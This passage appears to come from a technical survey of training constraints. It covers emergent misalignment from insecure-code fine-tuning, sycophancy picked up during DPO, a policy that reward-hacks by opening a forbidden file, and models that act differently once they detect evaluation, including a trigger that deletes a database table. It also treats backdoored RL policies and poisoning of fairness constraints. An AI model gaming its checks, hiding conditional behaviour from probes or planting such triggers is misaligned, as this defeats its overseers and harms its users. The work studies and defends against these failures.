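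The constraint is also only approximate in practice. It would be exact for plain gradient descent on the full matrix, but the researchers used AdamW, whose updates can violate the constraint even when the gradient satisfies it. Training two smaller matrices whose product is ΔW, as LoRA does, can also bring back some of the removed component. In one experiment, the average share of the update's size along uvᵀ was 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP, where no matrix exceeded 0.061.

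Their main theorem states when u and v identify the spurious concept. It assumes that each example's gradient is the sum of a spurious part and a task part. The spurious part is always a positive multiple α of the same matrix, u_S v_Sᵀ. The average task part, μ, is spread over r directions of roughly equal strength, because a complex task involves many different skills. Random variation around μ has a typical size of at most τ. With N examples,

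|u·u_S| |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√r) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N)),

where ᾱ is the average of α and a value of 1 means that both directions are exactly right. Over N examples, the spurious parts add up to Nᾱ along a single pair of directions, while no pair captures more than N‖μ‖/√r of the average task part. The top pair must therefore lie near the spurious one when Nᾱ is much larger. If the spurious part is five times the size of μ and r is 16, the product is at least 0.9 with enough data. If the two are equal in size, the guarantee drops to 0.5.

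A second theorem states that, under the same assumptions, GRASP removes nearly all of the spurious gradient but at most a fraction on the order of 1/√r of the average task gradient.

Both theorems assume that the spurious part is larger than the task part. Gilligan-Lee's team argues that this is plausible because a pretrained model can already code but does not predict that every programmer is malicious, so learning the persona requires a larger change. If the assumption is false, the algorithm still removes the top pair of directions, which may then belong to the task, so the team recommends inspecting the directions before removing them.

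GRASP was tested on the insecure-code task with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The model answered each of eight general questions 100 times, and task performance was measured by how often it wrote vulnerable code.

| Training method | Misaligned, excluding incoherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
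| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| The same, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of vulnerable code above the original model's 39.9%, and GRASP kept 97% of that increase. Finding no misaligned answers in 800 is a strong result, but all 800 were responses to the same eight questions.

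The comparison with CAFT is less certain because the CAFT figures appear to come from the original paper, and the two groups' ordinary fine-tunes probably differed. An 18-fold reduction to 0.5% implies a starting rate of about 9%, not 4.0%.

The labelled direction was the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Projecting it out of the gradients suppressed misalignment after one epoch (one pass through the data), but misalignment returned during the second. The researchers attribute this to the model re-encoding the persona along new directions. With GRASP, misalignment did not return within three epochs.

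In two further experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first used a dataset of subtly wrong medical advice. The goal was a model that followed the dataset's style on medical questions, scored from 0 to 5, without becoming misaligned elsewhere. The second used Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning, and measured how far the model's answers on other political topics moved to the right. The activation projections in the table below use GRASP's own directions, so they do not test the original CAFT procedure.

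| Training method | Misaligned answers | Medical style | Right-leaning answers | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | not given | not given | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Activation projection during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Activation projection during use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

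GRASP removed more than half of the political drift. Its financial answers were better than those of the other fine-tuned models but worse than the original model's, so fine-tuning on these posts damaged the skill it was meant to teach. In the medical experiment, projecting activations during training followed the dataset's style best but left more misalignment, so neither method was better on both measures. The counts are small, since 0.5% of 800 answers is four and 1.3% is about ten.

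### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Reading the training data does not always reveal an unwanted concept. Blank and colleagues found in 2026 that OLMo 3, an open language model, became much more sycophantic during direct preference optimization (DPO), although the data contained no apparent sycophancy. DPO gives a model pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains it to favor the chosen reply over the rejected one. In most of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo may have learned this difference from the pairs as a whole.

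Fel and colleagues tried to prevent this with their attribution penalty rather than a hard projection. They measured sycophancy by asking the model a multiple-choice question, telling it that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer. They found directions by comparing the model's pre-DPO activations on replies that changed the answer with those on replies that kept it. Steering along one such direction moved the rate of changed answers between 0% and 90%. The penalty discouraged the preference margin (how strongly the model favors the chosen reply) from depending on that direction.

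With the Gradient × Input version of the penalty, sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks. Results were similar for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because DPO without the penalty raised its sycophancy less. Penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1 worked at all three sizes.

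Most other approaches failed. A language model judge labelled less than 1% of the data sycophantic, with more sycophancy among the rejected replies than the chosen ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated the researchers' probe lowered sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, changing the rewards of individual examples, adding instructions to the training prompts and using the Shuffle version of the penalty all reduced DPO's benefits along with the sycophancy, much as a lower learning rate did. Preventative steering along the same direction had moderate success, which shows that steering toward a trait during training can help prevent it even when the data contain no clear examples of it.

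The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 blocks, and the penalty acted on the output of the 17th. Most of its effect came from the blocks just below. When the researchers copied five consecutive blocks from the penalized model into the one trained with ordinary DPO, the combined model had up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and its benchmark average stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary DPO model's. Copying single blocks from above the penalty had no effect.

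Information about sycophancy remained in the activations. Over one training run, the AUROC of a probe along the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly. The researchers recomputed the penalized direction every 10 steps during the 975-step run.

### A file the model may not read

Fel's team also tested a policy that takes actions and is explicitly forbidden to use one of its inputs. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A file named target.txt contained the exact value, but the instructions prohibited opening it. The model could succeed without opening the file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

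Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then lowered the reward of attempts whose activations scored high along a direction associated with forbidden actions. The model stopped opening the file within about ten updates and eventually solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. Training only on attempts that had not opened the file worked in just one of three runs.

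The restraint carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where the best move was stored in a forbidden file. Before training, the model opened that file in 30% of attempts. It opened the file in 99% of attempts after ordinary training on the number problems, and in at most 0.4% after training with the lowered reward.

The original probe's accuracy after training depended on how the score was used. When gradients could flow through the score, accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, because training could change the activations themselves. It stayed between 87% and 90% when the score only changed the reward. A refitted linear probe was at least 97% accurate in both cases. Because the score is part of the reward, this is also a soft constraint, whereas denying the model permission to open the file would be a hard one.

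### When the forbidden cue reveals a test

A designer cannot always withhold the protected input. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats signs of being tested as information that the policy should not use, because a language model that detects them can behave well in tests and differently in use. The paper cites work by Needham and colleagues, who found that language models distinguish evaluations from real use well above chance.

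Let R be the regime, which is evaluation or deployment with equal probability, and let O be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(O; R) measures how much O reveals about R. It is 0 if they are independent and ln 2, about 0.69, if O identifies the regime with certainty. If the harm from each action lies between 0 and B, the theorem states that the average harm in deployment differs from that in evaluation by at most

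B √(2 I(O; R)).

Suppose the only cue is right 60% of the time, which gives a mutual information of 0.020 and a bound of 0.20B. A policy that does the maximum harm whenever the cue points to deployment does so 60% of the time in deployment and 40% in evaluation, a difference that almost exactly reaches the bound. A cue that is right 90% of the time gives a bound of 0.86B. If the mutual information exceeds 0.5, the bound is larger than B and rules nothing out. This level is more likely to be exceeded in long interactions, because a model can combine many weak cues.

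The bound holds only if the same action causes the same harm in both regimes. The paper lets the harm depend on the regime, but then the theorem can fail. An action that causes no harm in a test and harm B in deployment produces a gap of B even if the model has no information about the regime.

To reduce the information a model can use, Santos-Grueiro trains it against a probe, much as Wen and colleagues did with imitators that copied earlier actions. The probe is a two-layer network that predicts the regime from the output of the model's last block, and a coefficient α sets how strongly training pushes the model to make the probe fail. Because the constraint is learned, and no step projects out a direction or fixes a weight, the model can make the probe fail while still encoding the regime in a form the probe cannot decode. A failing probe does not guarantee that the theorem's bound is small,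 because the bound depends on all the information about the regime.

The experiments used stand-ins for evaluation and deployment. In one, the model learned to tell a user whose profile read "Flat Earther" that the Earth is flat, and to tell a scientist that it is a sphere. In another, it learned to add a command that deletes a database table when the prompt gave the year as 2026 instead of 2025. The third tested whether a debug tag made the model reveal a memorized string. Santos-Grueiro raised α gradually during training.

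| Unwanted behavior | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that the Earth is flat | The probe fell to near chance at α ≈ 0.5, but the behavior stopped only at about 1.0 | The behavior stopped at about 0.375, while the probe still worked, and later returned |
| Deleting a table in 2026 | No effect on the behavior or the probe up to α = 1.0 | The behavior stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |
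| Revealing the string | Both the behavior and the probe's accuracy fell at about 0.83 | The behavior stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again |

The behavior and the probe's accuracy fell together in only one of the six combinations. In the first Qwen result, the probe was near chance but the behavior was fully conditional, so an auditor who relied on the probe would have cleared a model that still used the cue. In all three Llama results, a stronger push for invariance brought the behavior back at some point. Santos-Grueiro interprets this as possible re-encoding and concludes that the method makes conditional behavior harder to learn but does not eliminate it.

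Even the successes are weak evidence about real evaluations. Training lasted 80 steps, and the flat-Earth dataset was two short texts repeated 60 times each. Keyword searches on the answers to one or two fixed prompts determined whether a behavior had stopped. Because α rose with the number of training steps, its effect is confounded with that of longer training. In the first two experiments, the task data taught the unwanted behavior directly, so the model could become invariant only by fitting those data less well.

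Santos-Grueiro also cites work by Hua and colleagues, who steered a model's activations after training. Their model behaved as if it were deployed even when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test. An evaluator can apply such steering only during the test, which leaves the deployed model able to distinguish tests from deployment.

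## Attackers who control the policy's observations

Like a model that detects evaluations, a policy with a backdoor behaves well in tests and differently in use, but an attacker planted the backdoor and controls when it activates. The policy acts normally until its observations contain a trigger, such as a sticker in view of a self-driving car's camera, and then takes harmful actions. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who downloads such a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. The user does not know what the trigger looks like, so they have no labelled examples for fitting an eraser such as LEACE. The paper's method instead projects every observation onto the subspace that ordinary observations occupy, and gives the policy only the result.

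One triggered action can do lasting harm. In one toy example, an agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and a reward of 1 at every later step. If each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the previous step's, waiting is worth 99, compared with 1 for taking the immediate reward. An attacker needs to falsify only one observation to make the policy take the immediate reward and lose all the later ones.

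### Projection onto the clean subspace

The defence has four steps:

1. Run the policy in an environment known to be free of triggers and collect n states, each a list of D numbers.
2. Compute the states' covariance matrix and its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by the variance of the states along them. These variances are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D.
3. Keep the first d directions, which span the estimated safe subspace E. The other D − d directions span its complement, E⊥.
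4. During use, replace each observation s with its projection Ps onto E, and let the policy act on Ps.

The guarantee rests on three numbered assumptions:

- Clean states stay within a fixed distance of E, and extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution of suitable width.
- The policy's action probabilities change gradually. For some constant L, ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖₂ for any two states.
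- The trigger lies entirely in E⊥. The attacker may choose it using everything that has happened so far, but the average length of the triggered observation may not exceed a constant B.

The definition of a backdoor adds that the policy acts optimally on every clean state. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

Here V* is the expected total reward of an optimal policy without triggers, V is that of the projected policy under attack, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With the other constants fixed, the number of clean states must be at least proportional to

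d(D + log(2/δ)) / (g²(1 − γ)⁴ε²),

where g = λ_d − λ_{d+1} is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. Projection discards some information even without an attack, which gives the square-root term. The user has only an estimate of E, which gives ε. The trigger adds no loss, because P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps for any trigger f in E⊥.

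The bound can be too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.99 and each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, but 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. With L = 1, the discarded variance must be below 0.0001 for the bound to fall below 100. Dropping only directions with almost no variance tightens the bound, but it may leave a small gap g, and a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many clean states.

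Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the state was 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger set an unused byte, always zero in normal play, to 255. In Breakout, the state was 28,224 pixels, and the trigger was a small square in one corner. With up to 24 clean states in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout, the projected policy regained its normal score despite the trigger. The projection removed information the policy needed if it kept too few dimensions, and let the trigger affect the policy again if it kept too many.

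### Three coordinates, one of them projected out

Suppose a delivery robot observes its distance from the center of a path, its speed, and the reading of an obstacle sensor. No obstacle appeared during the clean runs, so the third number was always 0. The safe subspace consists of all points (x₁, x₂, 0), and the projection sets the third coordinate to 0.

If an attacker adds the trigger (0, 0, 5) to the observation (0.1, 1, 0), the result is (0.1, 1, 5). The projection removes the trigger and restores (0.1, 1, 0).

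The trigger (0.5, 0, 5) breaks the third assumption. After projection the observation is (0.6, 1, 0), so 0.5 of the trigger remains in a permitted coordinate. If the robot sometimes strayed as far as 0.6 during the clean runs, even a policy without a backdoor would steer to correct an error that does not exist. If it never strayed beyond 0.3, the attacker could have trained a backdoor that responds to 0.6. The projection cannot prevent this, because it leaves every point in the subspace unchanged, including points the clean runs never reached. The smoothness assumption limits the damage at each step, since the action probabilities can change by at most 0.5L in total.

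Now suppose a real obstacle produces a reading of 5. The observation is again (0.1, 1, 5), the projection again removes the 5, and the robot drives into the obstacle. No rule that uses only this observation could keep the real reading and discard the false one, because the two observations are identical. The theorem still holds because it concerns reward in the environment where the clean runs took place, which had no obstacles.

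### Triggers that look like normal data

An attacker who trains the policy can also choose a trigger that the projection will keep. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing tile in Breakout's wall as the trigger. Tiles disappear throughout the game, so those pixels vary in clean play, but the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible. The projection left the gap in the image, and the policy's score did not recover. Changing the number of dimensions did not help much. Eigenvectors describe the directions in which clean states vary, but not which combinations of values occur together.

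Vyas and colleagues suggest monitoring the policy's internal activations instead. In a different game, where an agent crosses a field of lava, a classifier trained only on clean episodes detected up to 92% of the episodes that contained a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones.

The trigger can also be a real event, such as an opponent's moves in a competitive game, which can activate a backdoor without altering any observation. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) count Bharti's defence among those that cover only one type of attack, because it assumes that the attacker adds a pattern to the observation.

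Projection can reduce a policy's performance even when it removes the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared projection with its own defence, which monitors the policy's action probabilities for unusual patterns. The table shows average scores over 1,000 rounds.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, projected | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
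| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

The projected policy scored roughly the same or higher when the trigger was present, so the projection probably removed most of the trigger's effect. But without a trigger, the policy kept only 39% to 54% of its normal score. Part of the difference from Bharti's results may come from the clean sample. Yu and colleagues collected ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps for the projection in their timing test, or at most 20,000 states, and neighboring states in an episode resemble each other. Bharti's group took each state from a separate episode and used 32,768 states to study the choice of dimension in Breakout.

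### A test on mobile-network control

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) applied the projection to mobile networks, whose operators may buy control policies from outside vendors. Each observation contained eight measurements, such as data rates and signal strength, over the last 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. The observations came from 16,482 recorded windows of network data. A small neural network chose between two actions, one that maintained the quality of service and one that degraded it. The projection kept 20 dimensions, estimated from 2,048 clean states. The researchers planted backdoors with four published methods and ran 80 episodes of 50 steps in each condition.

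In the main experiment, the researchers removed any part of the trigger that lay in the safe subspace before adding it to the observations, so Bharti's third assumption held by construction. The projection recovered 100% of the reward lost to each of the four attacks and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions. Recovery stayed at 100% as they cut the clean sample from 2,048 to 8.

It is unclear whether the 8 samples are states or episodes, because Uddin and colleagues use both words. Eight states span at most seven dimensions once their average is subtracted, fewer than the 20 the experiment was supposed to keep. Eight episodes of 50 steps would supply 400 states, which would be a much less surprising requirement.

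The control task also made recovery easy. Maintaining service was always the right action, so a policy that ignored its observations and always maintained service would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the projection stopped the trigger, but not that it preserved the information a controller needs for harder decisions. Most of the measured harm came from a fixed penalty that the researchers applied to each harmful action. The attack lowered the total reward to −4.91 with the penalty set to 0.12, but only to −0.16 with no penalty.

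In another experiment, the trigger could change the measurements freely. The researchers computed the ratio q of the length of the trigger's component outside the safe subspace to the trigger's total length. By the Pythagorean theorem, the component inside the subspace, which the projection cannot remove, has √(1 − q²) times the total length. The last column shows the results of replacing the projection with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations.

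| Attack | Share outside the subspace | Share left after projection | Reward recovered by projection | Reward recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | about 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | about 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | about 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | about 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

Uddin and colleagues conclude that the share outside the subspace determines recovery. The four attacks fit that pattern, but four cases are too few to establish it, and the damage must also depend on how strongly the policy responds to what remains. In another comparison in the same paper, recovery from SleeperNets was 7.5% instead of 22.1%.

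The system also raises an alarm when the discarded part of an observation is longer than it was for 99% of clean states. In the main experiment, this length separated triggered from clean observations with an AUROC of at least 0.98. For the three attacks that defeated the projection, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.62. A small neural network distinguished the two perfectly in all four cases, but its training data included triggered observations, which a defender would not normally have. The autoencoder is more practical because it needs only clean data.

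Uddin and colleagues did not run the defence on a live network, and they did not test an attacker who designs a trigger to survive the projection or the autoencoder. (They did test clean samples that contained some triggered states, which is a way of poisoning the estimate of the subspace.)

### When a model ignores changes that matter

The robot that drives into an obstacle is an example of excessive invariance, where a model's output stays the same even though the correct output has changed. Most research on adversarial attacks is about the opposite error, in which a tiny change to the input alters the output when it shouldn't.

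In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. They built invertible networks, which can be run backwards to reconstruct an image from the network's final values. They then combined the values that determine the class from one image with all the remaining values from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the class scores of the first. This happened even though the networks weren't trained to ignore anything, because ordinary training doesn't require a network to use more of the image than it needs to predict the label.

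Deliberate invariance can make a policy more vulnerable to such attackers. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied handwritten-digit classifiers that others had trained to give the same answer after any change to an image below a set size. Some had been proved to do so. The researchers found changes within that limit that made human judges see a different digit. The classifiers kept their original answers, as intended, and so were wrong.

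Unlike their classifiers, which tolerate changes up to a fixed size in every direction, a projection tolerates changes of any size in a few directions, so the policy cannot detect a hazard in one of those directions, however large. A designer who projects out an untrusted sensor needs another source of the same information, or a reason to believe that the policy can do without it. An alarm on the discarded component can also help. In the example, the alarm could not distinguish a real obstacle from a false reading, but it could stop the robot in both cases.

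### Principal-component defences and adaptive attacks

The eigenvectors in Bharti's defence are the principal components of the clean states. Researchers had tried similar defences on image classifiers years earlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that images altered by an attacker had unusually large components along the lowest-ranked directions, which could reveal an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues trained classifiers on only the leading components. Li and Li applied principal component analysis to a network's internal layers.

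Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated these three proposals and seven others with attacks that took the defence into account. On handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel's signal came from pixels near the border of the image, which are almost always blank. Existing attacks changed those pixels because they weren't designed to avoid them. When Carlini and Wagner left the border alone, the signal disappeared. The unused byte in Bharti's Boxing experiment is a similar case, since a value that never varies in clean data is easy to protect, but an informed attacker can easily avoid it.

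An uninformed attack can make a projection look more robust than it is. Suppose the score is w·s with w = (1, 1, 4), the defence sets the third coordinate to zero, and an attacker can change the observation by a total length of at most 1.

| Attack | Direction of the change | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Along (1, 1, 4) | 4.24 |
| Defence, attacker unaware of it | Along (1, 1, 4) | 0.47 |
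| Defence, attacker aware of it | Along (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 |

The unaware attacker uses most of the permitted length on a coordinate that the defence deletes. A test with that attack would suggest that the projection makes the policy nine times harder to influence, when the true factor is three.

The resulting rule is to evaluate every defence against an adaptive adversary, but it has proved hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively, often with attacks poorly matched to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in documents. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against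 most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

Work on backdoored policies does not consistently test defenses against adaptive attackers. Bharti's theorem allows the attacker to adapt to everything that has happened, but only within E⊥, and both experiments used a fixed trigger. Vyas and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test because they chose their missing tile with the projection's weakness in mind. Guo and Huang include adaptive attacks among their tests. The obvious way to evade Yu and colleagues' detector is to keep the policy's action probabilities close to normal, but they leave that attack for future work.

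### Fairness constraints and small attacks

A constraint on a policy's weights can also change how easily an attacker can move a case across the decision boundary. For a linear score f = w·x + b, the smallest change to the input x that reaches the boundary has length |f|/‖w‖, called the margin. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that making a model fairer can reduce its robustness to small attacks, and that each group's distance from the decision boundary is a key part of the explanation. They support this with a theoretical analysis and experiments on several image-recognition tasks, and propose a training method that better balances fairness and robustness.

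The earlier projection of w = (2, 1, 3) to (1.2, −0.6, 3), which gave two groups equal average scores, shows how this can happen. Let b = 0.

| Applicant | Margin before the constraint | Margin after it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The constraint makes the first applicant's acceptance more than four times easier to reverse and the second applicant's about twice as hard to reverse. The average margin tends to shrink when the constraint removes a direction that separated good candidates from bad ones, because the remaining inputs distinguish them less clearly. But the equation w·u = 0 does not by itself imply that margins shrink.

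A policy's robustness also depends on which inputs the attacker can change. Tran and colleagues consider attacks that may alter any part of an image. If the attacker controls only the protected input z, the change needed to reverse a decision is |f|/|k|, where k is the weight on z. This change grows without limit as k approaches zero, so excluding z prevents the attack, even if the policy becomes more sensitive to changes in other inputs. A designer therefore has to measure margins against the changes the expected attacker can make, both before and after imposing the constraint.

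### Free movement along a known subspace

Sensitive subspace robustness, or SenSR, uses attacks during training to make a classifier ignore chosen directions. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2020) introduced it in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. The designer first estimates a subspace V along which differences should not affect the output. For a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative, for instance, V can contain the directions in which the representations of people's names differ. The distance between two inputs then leaves out V:

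d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ(I − P_V)(x − x′),

where P_V projects onto V. During training, an adversary moves the examples to raise the loss as much as possible, subject to a limit on the average cost. Movement along V is free, and all other movement uses up the budget. The classifier learns to keep its loss low on the examples that result.

If an adversary can move examples any distance along the directions in V, a linear classifier with logistic loss has a finite worst-case loss only when its weights w satisfy the hard constraint w·v = 0 for every v in V. If w·v is not zero for some v, the adversary can make the loss grow without limit by moving an example along v.

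In principle, the same is true of any classifier, because a function that never changes along V depends only on the part of the input outside V. A designer could get the same function by projecting V out first. But SenSR searches for the worst movement in a limited number of gradient steps, and a neural network may still respond to movements that the search missed. Projection gives exact invariance to V, whatever the later layers do. SenSR adds some protection against small changes in other directions, which projection doesn't provide. Both depend on the designer's choice of V, and neither stops a classifier from using proxies outside it.

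### Bounded movement in every direction

Policy smoothing requires no knowledge of which direction an attacker will use, but it assumes a limit on the size of the attack. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each coordinate of every observation before the policy acts on it. (This is a different Kumar from the one whose group tested INLP.)

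The attacker adds a perturbation of length r₁ at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on, subject to

√(r₁² + r₂² + …) ≤ B,

where B is now a budget for the whole episode. The attacker may save this budget for important moments. In the game of Pong, for example, an action matters much more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is moving away. Earlier methods tried to certify that each individual action would stay the same, and gave no useful guarantee about the total reward if even one action changed. Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly. If the smoothed policy reaches some target reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

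Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof must cover an attacker who adapts to earlier events in the episode, including the effects of earlier noise. Standard results for image classifiers do not apply, because the perturbed observations no longer follow a simple normal distribution around a fixed point. Kumar and colleagues prove that, across all environments and policies, the worst case is an attacker who uses the whole budget on one coordinate at the first step. They also construct an environment and a policy for which the bound is exact, so improving it would require further assumptions.

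Suppose p is 0.95 and σ is 1. A budget of 0.5 leaves a guaranteed success rate of 87%, a budget of 1 leaves 74%, and a budget of 2 leaves 36%. The trigger (0, 0, 5) has length 5, so using it once reduces the guarantee to 0.04%. Raising σ extends the guarantee to larger attacks, but the policy must then perform well with noisier observations.

Projection removes a trigger of any size in the excluded directions, while smoothing limits the effect of small changes in any direction. A designer could combine them by projecting each observation and then adding noise. The trigger (0.5, 0, 5) would then count as a perturbation of length 0.5, and an attacker who used it at four steps would make a total perturbation of length √(4 × 0.25) = 1. If the combined policy still succeeded 95% of the time without an attack, its guaranteed success rate under this attack would be 74%, but it would still be unable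 to detect the real obstacle.

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothing on the Atari games Pong and Freeway and on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They estimated each smoothed policy's normal performance from 10,000 episodes. In Pong and the pole-balancing task, the reward certified under any attack within the budget exceeded the reward that unprotected policies earned under one practical attack. The Pong result is for a single round of about 100 steps. The certificates did not scale to a full game, partly because the same change to each observation uses a larger budget over more steps. An attacker who changes every observation by 0.1 uses a budget of 1 over 100 steps but 10 over 10,000 steps.

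They also attacked the smoothed policies and found them much more robust than the certificate guarantees. They note that this gap could come from a loose certificate or from a weak attack, since smoothed policies are hard to attack in practice. The certificate holds in either case because it covers attackers of any skill.

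## Attackers who control the data that set the constraint

A constraint computed from data can hold exactly and still point in the wrong direction. An attacker can cause this through data poisoning, by adding or altering some of the examples the designer uses to compute the constraint. Unlike a trigger, poisoned data corrupt the constraint before the policy runs, so the attacker needs no access to later observations.

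Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have average representations of (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the true difference is (1, 0). An attacker adds 50 points at (0, 10) to the second group. That group's average becomes (1,000/1,050, 500/1,050), so the estimated difference is about (0.95, 0.48), which is 26.6° away from the true direction. Projecting out the estimated direction leaves 44.7% of the length of the true difference (the sine of 26.6°). A check on the poisoned data still shows zero difference between the projected group averages.

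The projection keeps a single number, h₁ − 2h₂. LEACE sends the same direction to zero, so it keeps the same number. If the genuine points are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, that number separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.76 before erasure and 0.5 after correct erasure. A constraint on a policy's weights fails in the same way. The weights (1, −2) give the two groups equal average scores on the poisoned data, but the genuine groups' average scores differ by 1.

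The tilt depends on the number of added points multiplied by their distance, so a single point at (0, 500) has the same effect as the 50 points. Fifty points at (0, 200) would tilt the estimate by 84°. The projection would then keep 99.5% of the group difference and delete nearly all of the second coordinate, which might hold the applicants' qualifications. Fifty points at (−20, 0) would make the two averages equal, so the designer would find no difference to remove.

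A zero weight on z does not have this weakness, because the designer sets it without using data.

### Poisoning a fairness constraint

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers trained for equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same error rate among people with positive labels and the same error rate among people with negative labels. Training keeps the fairness gap, the larger of the two differences between groups, below a tolerance δ on the training data.

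The attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model, its training settings and the constraint. The attacker may add εn records to the n clean ones, but they must describe real people. In adversarial sampling, the attacker only chooses which genuine records to add, as someone who controls data collection could. In adversarial labelling, the attacker may also flip the labels of the added records.

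Finding the best set of records exactly is intractable, so Chang and colleagues build it one record at a time. Their most effective algorithm maintains a stand-in model, trained without the constraint, and repeats three steps:

1. Score every available record by adding ε times the stand-in's loss on it to λ times the fairness gap that would result from adding εn copies of it to the clean data.
2. Add the record with the highest score to the poison.
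3. Update the stand-in with one gradient step on the clean data and the new record.

A variant also includes the fairness gap in step 3 to imitate the constrained model more closely. It did less damage, and the researchers warn that it may converge to a model far from the real constrained one, or not converge at all.

The experiments used two datasets: COMPAS, with 5,278 criminal records and race as the protected attribute, and Adult, with 48,842 census records and gender as the protected attribute. Logistic regression was only 66.6% accurate on COMPAS, so the researchers kept the 60% of records that a preliminary model fitted best, which raised accuracy to 94%. The harder records went into the attacker's pool. The table gives fairness gaps on clean COMPAS test data, averaged over 100 runs, when the training data had one poisoned record for every ten clean ones.

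| Added records | Unconstrained | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Sampling attack that ignores the gap (λ = 0) | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
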